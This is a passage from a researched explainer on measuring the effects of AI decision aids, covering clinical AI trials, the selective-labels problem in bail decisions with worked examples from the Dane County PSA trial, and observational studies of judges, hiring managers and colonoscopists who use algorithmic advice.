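Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that doctors found nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure among patients they examined with the AI stethoscope as among those they did not. This comparison is not randomised. Doctors are more likely to listen to the hearts of breathless patients, who are more likely to have heart failure anyway. The randomised comparison includes every patient in a practice, whether or not a doctor used the device on them, so it measures the effect of supplying the stethoscopes. It provides little evidence of what the device could do if doctors used it regularly.

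Two large trials found that patients benefited. In *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026) randomly assigned 77 hospitals in China to use an AI system or give usual care, and studied 21,603 stroke patients there. Patients in the hospitals with the system had fewer new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths within three months. According to *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, the system analysed brain scans, suggested the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments from guidelines. The trial tested these functions together, so it cannot show which one helped. A likely reason for the benefit is that stroke guidelines include several treatments already known to prevent further strokes, so patients' health should improve quickly if the system leads doctors to give those treatments more often.

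An earlier trial, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, tested an AI that used electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to warn doctors about hospital patients at high risk of dying. Of the 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors could receive the warning and 4.3% when they could not. The benefit was mainly among patients the AI had classed as high-risk. The trial randomised individual patients, although only 39 doctors treated them all. Contamination was probably a smaller problem than at Penda, because doctors cannot easily learn to spot what the AI detects in an electrocardiogram, and so cannot apply it to patients without a warning.

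Both trials studied hospital patients, among whom serious events are common enough to measure and doctors can prevent some of them by acting promptly. AI warnings of cardiac arrest also look promising on hospital wards. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) found fewer arrests and deaths among patients whose care followed the AI's alerts, and better results where staff complied with more of them. But the study did not randomise patients, and staff who respond quickly to alerts may also give better care in other ways.

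*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a protocol from October 2026, describes a planned randomised trial with a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every cluster starts without the tool and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Hospitals that would refuse to go without the tool may agree to this design because they would all get it eventually. However, the researchers will have to separate the tool's effect from other changes on the wards over the same months.

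## A randomised trial in court and the problem of unseen outcomes

A judge's bail decision determines what anyone can observe about the defendant afterwards. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return to court or to require *cash bail*, money he must deposit before going free. If she releases him without cash bail, the court will find out whether the police arrest him again while his case is open, but if she requires it, nobody will know what he would have done without it.

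### Selective labels

Statisticians call the possible results of a case its *potential outcomes*. A defendant has one potential outcome if the judge releases him without cash bail and another if she requires it, and only one of them happens. The decisions that researchers want to assess therefore also determine which outcomes they can see. Lakkaraju and others called this problem *selective labels* in 2017, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate it. What happens after a judge requires cash bail doesn't show what would have happened without it. A defendant who cannot pay stays in jail, where he has little chance to commit a new crime, and one who pays has a financial reason to appear for trial.

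To score a judge's accuracy, researchers would need four counts.

| Judge's decision | Defendants who would stay out of trouble if released | Defendants who would be rearrested if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | True negatives | False negatives |
| Cash bail | False positives | True positives |

Court records give both counts in the first row but only the total for the second, because nobody can tell which cash bails were unnecessary and therefore false positives. Scoring judges only on the people they release would reward harshness, since a judge who required cash bail from everyone would have no mistakes counted.

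An algorithm is just as hard to evaluate. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge hears in court that 60 of them have jobs and families nearby, and she releases those 60. Police later rearrest six. If she had released the other 40 too, police would have rearrested 20 of them. Anyone who tests an algorithm on the released defendants will conclude that people with this record carry a 10% risk, but the true figure for all 100 is 26%. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) warn that ignoring information the judge had but the records lack leads to misleading evaluations.

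Researchers can calculate an exact score if they assume the records contain everything relevant the judge knew. Without that assumption, they can often calculate only a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives results of both kinds. Studies of court records have also compared strict judges with lenient ones, an approach that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) traces to work on bail.

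### What randomising the advice reveals

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trial can measure how much advice changes a judge's error rate even though nobody can measure the error rate itself. The two main conditions are that the court chooses at random the cases in which the judge sees the advice, and that the advice affects what defendants do only by changing the judge's decision.

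Consider the defendants who would stay out of trouble if released. Random assignment makes their share, *q*, the same in both groups apart from chance. The judge either releases such a person, which is a true negative, or requires cash bail, which is a false positive. With TN and FP as shares of all cases, and the subscripts 1 and 0 for judges with and without advice,

*q* = TN₁ + FP₁ = TN₀ + FP₀,

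and therefore

FP₁ − FP₀ = −(TN₁ − TN₀).

If advice leads judges to release more people who stay out of trouble, unnecessary cash bails must have fallen by the same amount. (One line of the published article omits the minus sign, but its main theorem is correct.) False negatives are visible in both groups, so

change in error rate = (FN₁ − FN₀) − (TN₁ − TN₀),

and court records contain everything on the right-hand side.

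Here is an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group.

| Result | With advice | Without advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 170 | 165 | +5 |
| Released and not rearrested | 530 | 515 | +15 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 | −20 |

The judges with advice released five more people whom police rearrested, which adds five mistakes. They also released 15 more people whom police did not rearrest, so they must have required unnecessary cash bail from 15 fewer people. Total mistakes fell by ten in 1,000, or one percentage point.

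The error rates themselves remain unknown. If 100 of the 300 cash bails with advice were unnecessary, the judges were wrong in 27% of cases with advice and 28% without it. If 250 were unnecessary, they were wrong in 42% of cases with advice and 43% without it. The records are consistent with both possibilities, and the difference is one percentage point in each.

The method removes the bias from selective labels, but it needs many cases. In this example the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 points, so a one-point improvement could easily be due to chance. A trial would need roughly 88,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that small.

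The answer also depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release that ends in a rearrest. If the first counts *w* times as much as the second, the change in the example is 5 − 15*w* per 1,000 cases.

| Weight on an unnecessary cash bail | Change in weighted errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 |
| 2 | −25 |

Two people can agree on every number in the trial and still disagree about whether the advice helped. Someone who thinks a rearrest is five times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail should conclude that the advice did harm, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad should conclude that it helped. Statistics can show which weightings of these outcomes favour the advice, but choosing a weighting is a moral and political decision.

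### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is a simple points formula based on nine factors, such as age and past convictions, and it does not use race or gender. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of committing a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

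In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the PSA in every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The clerk assigned numbers in order, and prosecutors could not steer a case into either group because they could not see the next number. In both groups the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

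The published analysis covers interim data on 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest during the study.

| Judge's decision and PSA's recommendation | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release | 510 | 543 |
| Both for cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge released, PSA recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge required cash bail, PSA recommended release | 89 | 70 |
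| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. It did not make the judge more lenient or harsher overall, since 705 people in each group avoided cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants.

They call these estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation suggests that the trial could have missed a useful improvement. In Imai and colleagues' 2020 counts, the judge released 202 people who were rearrested and 503 who were not when the PSA was provided. Without it, the figures were 211 and 494. The formula gives an error rate 1.7 points lower with the PSA, with a 95% interval from about 9 points lower to 5.5 points higher. The later analysis used updated data and adjusted for differences between defendants, so its interval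 will differ somewhat.

If the PSA only moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of her decisions. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, a trial this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant improvement. The interim result therefore rules out a very large benefit but is weak evidence against a modest one.

### The tool without the judge

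No group in the trial used the PSA alone to make decisions. But researchers have its recommendation for every case, so they can ask how it would have performed. Where the PSA and the judge agree, they make the same mistakes, so any difference in performance comes from the cases where they disagree.

In the group without advice, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and court records show what they did after release. She also required cash bail from 89 people for whom the PSA recommended release, and nobody knows what they would have done if released without it. Suppose police rearrested 50 of the 195. Following the PSA would then have meant unnecessary cash bail for the other 145. The rest of the comparison depends on what the 89 would have done, and the table shows the two extremes.

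| PSA's mistakes minus the judge's | If all 89 would have been rearrested | If none of the 89 would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | +145 | +56 |
| Release followed by rearrest | +39 | −50 |
| All errors | +184 | +6 |

The exact difference is unknown, but in this example the PSA alone must make more errors than the judge. Ranges like this are called *bounds*. They are narrow when the judge releases most of the people whom the tool would release, because few outcomes are missing. The judge released 89% of these people in the group with advice and 85% in the other group. Since random assignment should make these people alike in both groups, the group with advice helps to narrow the bounds.

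With the real outcomes, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. The rate of releases followed by rearrest generally did not differ significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA's decisions are less accurate than the judge's, which is somewhat too strong for rearrest. Across all defendants, the evidence that the judge did better is clear only if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ends in rearrest. With equal weights, the overall comparison is inconclusive, although the judge did significantly better among non-white defendants.

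The result also depends on which event the PSA is supposed to predict. In a longer preprint of the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the judge does better than the PSA at weights of 1.63 and above when the event is a missed court date, and at weights of only 0.35 and above when it is a violent crime. Only about 5% of cases were followed by a violent rearrest, so a tool that often recommends cash bail will usually be wrong if the event is violent crime. The PSA was not clearly better than the judge for any of the three events at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

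The researchers also asked Llama 3, a 2024 LLM, to make the same decisions. It too was harsher than the judge and imposed more unnecessary cash bail. The model saw only the PSA's inputs, while the judge had the police account and the hearing, so this result is weak evidence of how a stronger model with the full file would perform.

The same data can be used to choose when to show a judge the advice. The best simple rule was to provide the PSA only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. This rule would withhold the PSA in the vast majority of cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that it would lower the error rate by only one percentage point compared with never providing the PSA.

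### The final results

The full trial has since ended, and its results are also disappointing for the PSA. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the court had the PSA, compared with 58% when it did not. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group were rearrested, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The PSA also made no significant difference to missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

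Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if they had to pay a small amount.

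If the second explanation is right, rearrest rates are a poor test of whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. If the PSA had helped her move cash bail from safe defendants to risky ones, her error rate would have fallen, but total rearrests would hardly have changed, because cash bail prevents so few of them. Measuring accuracy would require applying the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues to the whole trial, and no such analysis seems to have been published. Their 2025 article still used only about 40% of the enrolled cases. Using the full data might cut the margin of error from about seven points to about five.

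The county planned to provide the PSA in all eligible cases from January 2020, without waiting for the trial's results, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* acknowledges that the trial found neither benefit nor harm, but still describes the PSA as something that court officials may use.

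### When advice changes more than the bail decision

The method fails if advice affects defendants in some way other than through the choice between release and cash bail. This is a concern in Dane County because the PSA system also recommended a level of supervision. A judge who saw that recommendation might release someone they would have released anyway but order more frequent check-ins, which could prevent a crime.

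In the invented trial, suppose that extra supervision prevented ten rearrests among the 700 people released with advice. Without that supervision, police would have rearrested 180 of them and the other 520 would not have been rearrested. The error rate would have been one point higher with advice, instead of one point lower. Each prevented rearrest counts twice, as a mistake avoided and as an extra safe person released, although the judge has become no better at telling who is safe. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave supervision and other conditions of release out of their analysis.

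Defendants might also behave differently if they knew their PSA results. The prosecution and defence saw the results whenever the judge did, so a lawyer could have told a client about them or raised them at the hearing.

Another assumption is that advice in one case does not influence decisions in others. A judge who sees the PSA in half her cases could apply what she learns from it to the rest. The second Penda study avoided this problem by randomising clinicians instead of patients. Counting only first arrests prevents a defendant's earlier score from affecting his own later case, but it does not stop the judge from learning. However, the researchers cite evidence from the trial that is consistent with little influence between cases.

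The results come from one county and a points formula that anyone could work out on paper. A more accurate tool might help more, and judges elsewhere might use the same tool differently. Some evidence suggests that the effect also varies between defendants. Imai and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. In their data, 16% of women with the PSA and 21% without it had to post cash bail, but with only 400 women, that gap could be due to chance.

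### Which bail decisions count as correct

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision only by what the defendant would do if released without cash bail. They acknowledge that the right decision may also depend on what the defendant would do under cash bail. The table shows what their measure leaves out.

| If released without cash bail | If the judge requires cash bail | How the measure scores cash bail | What cash bail achieves |
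|---|---|---|---|
| No rearrest | No rearrest | Wrong | Nothing |
| No rearrest | Rearrest | Wrong | Causes a rearrest |
| Rearrest | No rearrest | Right | Prevents a rearrest |
| Rearrest | Rearrest | Right | Nothing |

Suppose 250 defendants in 1,000 would be rearrested if released without cash bail, and requiring it would prevent 50 of those rearrests. A judge who required cash bail from exactly those 250 people would have a perfect score, but in 200 cases the money or the time in jail would not have prevented a rearrest. If Griffin and colleagues are right about how few people cash bail deters, many of the decisions that count as correct in Dane County required cash bail that did not prevent a rearrest.

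*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes both outcomes into account in a sister trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. This requires a stronger assumption, that defendants who look the same in the researchers' data would behave alike on average whichever decision they received. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in Wisconsin because Utah judges decided from documents without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those documents. Without a hearing, defendants also could not know whether the judge had seen the PSA.

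In Utah the judges were harsher than the tool, the reverse of the pattern in Dane County. They released about 18% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA, and about 24% when they did. Whether that was an improvement depends on the weight given to new crimes, to the burden of cash bail, and to the regret of imposing it on someone who would not have committed a new crime anyway. When the burden of cash bail is given more weight, the results favour giving judges the PSA over a wider range of values. Under other weights, they favour not giving judges the PSA or are too uncertain to favour either option.

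## Records of deployed systems

Courts, firms and hospitals usually adopt AI systems without running a trial. Researchers can still learn something about the systems' effects from the records if they can find a fair comparison in them.

### Finding a comparison

The simplest comparison is between decisions before and after adoption. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* reports that three doctors at a rural American hospital found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 30.1% of colonoscopy patients before adopting polyp-detection software and in 35.8% afterwards. The main threat to such a comparison is anything else that changed at about the same time. The same rise could appear if the later patients were older, or if the doctors had begun to inspect the bowel more slowly.

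Researchers can allow for some of these changes when places adopt a system at different times, which they call *staggered adoption*. Suppose new employees at one branch of a firm stay for an average of 100 days before it adopts a hiring test and 120 days afterwards. Over the same period, the average at a branch without the test rises from 90 days to 100. If the first branch would also have gained about ten days without the test, then the test added about ten more. That assumption fails if, for example, the firm sends the test first to branches where a new manager is already reducing turnover.

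Chance can also provide a comparison, as when a court gives each case to whichever judge is on duty. If two judges receive similar defendants and get different results, the judges themselves probably explain the difference. The main risk is that their cases differ, since a judge who works on Saturday nights sees different arrests from one who works on Tuesday mornings. Researchers therefore compare judges who work the same kind of shift. This design shows how judges differ from one another, but researchers need a further step to learn anything about the advice judges receive.

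### Effects that fade

Kentucky has scored the risk posed by defendants since 1976, according to an article by the Minneapolis Fed, and it made the assessments mandatory in 2011. The Intercept (2020) describes law professor Megan Stevenson's study of the 2011 change. In the first months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said that judges were returning to their earlier habits. A study that ended after a few months would therefore have measured more than twice the effect that remained in 2016.

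Virginia gave judges risk scores to help them decide how long to imprison people convicted of serious crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but that neither public safety nor the incarceration rate detectably improved. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. According to the summary of a talk by Stevenson, Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), judges were explicitly told that the scores were supposed to lower the prison population.

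Stevenson and Doleac think judges' discretion explains much of this. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests they had goals other than preventing crime. For example, a judge might give a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score because she considers young people less to blame. Reoffending is then a poor measure of whether she achieved her goal, though it is still a good measure for a government that introduced the scores to reduce crime.

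The average also hides large differences between judges. *Judging Risk*, which combines sentencing data with a survey, found that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the scores and disagreed about whether they should use them.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

Researchers can also use Kentucky's records to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation for lenient bail if the defendant's score was below a cut-off. Defendants just above the cut-off had almost the same risk as those just below it, but their judges received no recommendation. Changes in their bail decisions therefore show how decisions for defendants just below the cut-off would probably have changed without one.

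Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Since judges already had the scores, the recommendations gave them little new information about the defendants. Albright suggests that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it in her defence.

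The models in the theory section treat advice as information, so they leave out its use as protection from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides some evidence of this effect. Judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed. People may therefore agree with an AI more often to protect themselves from blame, without making better decisions.

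In slides on the Kentucky study, Albright also reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Racial bias could explain this pattern, but so could a difference in something that judges can see and the score leaves out, such as the details of the alleged crime. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to know what the defendants did next as well as what the judges decided.

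### Judges who overrule the algorithm

A judge may overrule an algorithm because she has relevant information that the algorithm doesn't use, or because she misjudges the risk. She may also rank defendants by risk as the algorithm does, but want to release more people, or fewer. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), also by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, separates these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the paper compares her decisions with releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores.

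| Why the judge overrules the algorithm | Misconduct among the people she releases, compared with the algorithm's choices |
|---|---|
| She wants a different release rate | The same |
| She has useful private information | Lower |
| She misjudges who is risky | Higher |

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States from 2016 to 2020. Judges overruled 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

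When a judge detains a defendant the algorithm would have released, nobody knows how that defendant would have behaved (the selective labels problem). Angelova and colleagues use other judges' records to estimate the misconduct rate if all such defendants were released. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, a judge who releases 80% sees misconduct in 12% of those she releases, and one who releases 90% sees it in 13%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 14%. Because the judges receive similar defendants, this estimate can be used for all of them.

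The judges did worse than the algorithm on average. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been among the algorithm's choices. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The standard error is about six percentage points, so the share who did better could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

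Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. They estimate a misconduct rate of 14.7% if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9% among the 83% of defendants who actually went free, which implies that only about 9% of detained defendants would have misbehaved. But if the true rate for everyone were 16.7%, near the top of its plausible range, the figure for detained defendants would be about 20%, and the judges would have done somewhat better than chance. The comparison with the algorithm is more robust, since at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm in a more cautious version that relies less on extending the line.

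As in Virginia, the judges might have been pursuing goals the study does not measure, but this is less likely here because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The less accurate judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too.

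The judges' reactions to earlier cases are further evidence of error. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less accurate judges lowered their release rate by up to about 12 percentage points, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), although such a case is almost no help in assessing the next defendant. The more accurate judges showed no such reaction. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, none of which the algorithm considered. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

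These results can be reconciled with the trial in Dane County, where the tool alone often did worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to the judge's, so a cut-off that is too harsh would not affect their comparison. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still recommend detaining too many of them.

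All 62 judges saw the algorithm's advice, so the study compares advised judges to the algorithm alone. It has no figures for the same judges without advice. The advice may have improved the decisions of judges who still did worse than the algorithm.

### Managers who overrule a job test

Employers face the same question when a manager hires an applicant with a middling test score over one with a high score. Nobody knows how long the rejected applicant would have stayed, which is the selective labels problem. Comparing the manager's middling-scoring hires with his high-scoring hires doesn't help either, because the middling-scoring hires might leave sooner on average even if each was a better choice than the particular applicant he rejected.

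Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, compared managers instead of individual hires at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If managers made exceptions because they knew something useful about applicants, those who made more should have had better hires, so the result suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes.

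A manager might accept shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues checked for this trade-off using output per hour, which some of the firms recorded, and concluded that it was unlikely to explain the result. A remaining difficulty is that a manager can appear to hire against the test without choosing to. If the best applicants at one branch often take other jobs before they get an offer, its manager will seem to make many exceptions and will also end up with weaker staff.

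The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, which also allowed a staggered-adoption comparison. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that testing increased the time employees stayed by about 15%. Managers kept the final decision, so this is evidence of augmentation. The result on exceptions suggests that the firms would have gained more if managers had overruled the test less. This does not mean that every manager should lose the right to overrule it, because the average could hide a skilled minority like the one Angelova and colleagues found among judges.

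### Did colonoscopists lose skill?

Records can also show how people's own abilities change after they start working with AI. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compares the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before it arrived with those they performed without it in the three months after.

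| Colonoscopies | Patients | Share in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when the software was on.

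Changes in the patients could explain some of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. However, the reason for the colonoscopy is missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody could adjust for.

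Workload is a more serious objection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the study excluded the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that ordinary trends over time and seasonal variation could have contributed.

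The study included only doctors who worked in both periods, so new staff cannot explain the fall. But detection dropped by 15 points among the five women and by three points among the 14 men, and the drop among the men could be due to chance. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as it would if those rates had been high partly by luck. These differences make it harder to attribute the fall to the software alone.

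Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp. A change in attention seems more likely. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their effort from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as making sure that they have seen the whole bowel. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses and call for trials.

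### What later studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
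|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unassisted detection had changed significantly by the end. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so the harm there may have been real but temporary. The measures also differ. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, and its rate of advanced adenomas did not change. Doctors could miss more tiny growths without affecting the Norwegian figures.

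The Norwegian study is not strong evidence that doctors keep their skills, either. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors gained practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre with the software in half its examination rooms. As in Poland, the doctors kept using it with some patients and examined others without it. Their unassisted detection did not decline over three years, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas kept improving. This is evidence against the idea that alternating between working with and without the software always reduces detection. But other things may have changed over the three years, and the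 patients in the two kinds of room may have differed. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that doctors found 31 invasive cancers among patients examined without the software and 16 among the same number examined with it. They think unmeasured differences between the patients probably explain the gap.

So it remains unclear whether the software makes doctors worse at detection when they work without it, though a lasting loss looks less likely than a temporary one. Records also suggest that the software's benefit can vary within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. In each doctor's first three procedures of the day, the detection rate was 49.9% with the software and 39.4% without it. In later procedures, it was 39.9% with the software and 40.9% without it. The researchers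 suspect that doctors tire of the alerts, although the patients seen later in the day may also have differed from those seen earlier.

### A baseline that moves

Any lasting effect on skill changes the standard against which researchers judge the advice. In a test of augmentation, "the human alone" can mean someone who has never used the AI or someone who uses it every day and is working without it for the moment. The two gains are related by

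gain over the old baseline = gain over the current baseline + change in unassisted performance.

In Poland, doctors with the software did 2.9 points better than the same doctors without it in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than they had done before it arrived:

−3.1 = 2.9 − 6.0.

Chance could explain either of the differences involving the software, but they show how the same records can make it look helpful or harmful. Budzyń and colleagues argue that this may have affected randomised trials of the software. If doctors in a trial use it on some days and not on others, and become less attentive on the days without it, the trial will exaggerate its benefit.

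A comparison can also understate the benefit of AI advice. In the Penda quality-improvement study, clinicians seemed to learn from the tool's warnings, so comparing their assisted work with their own later unassisted work would miss part of the benefit.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software should compare it with doctors who have never used it. A hospital deciding whether to switch off software it already has should use its doctors' current unassisted performance, perhaps allowing for some recovery. It also needs to know how they would cope if the system failed. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

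The LLM records from Penda's clinics and the Pakistani judges' chatbot each cover less than a year, which is too short to show whether professionals gradually stop using the advice, as judges did in Kentucky, or become worse at working without it. To measure such a change later, an employer needs to record its staff's unassisted work before they start using the tool.
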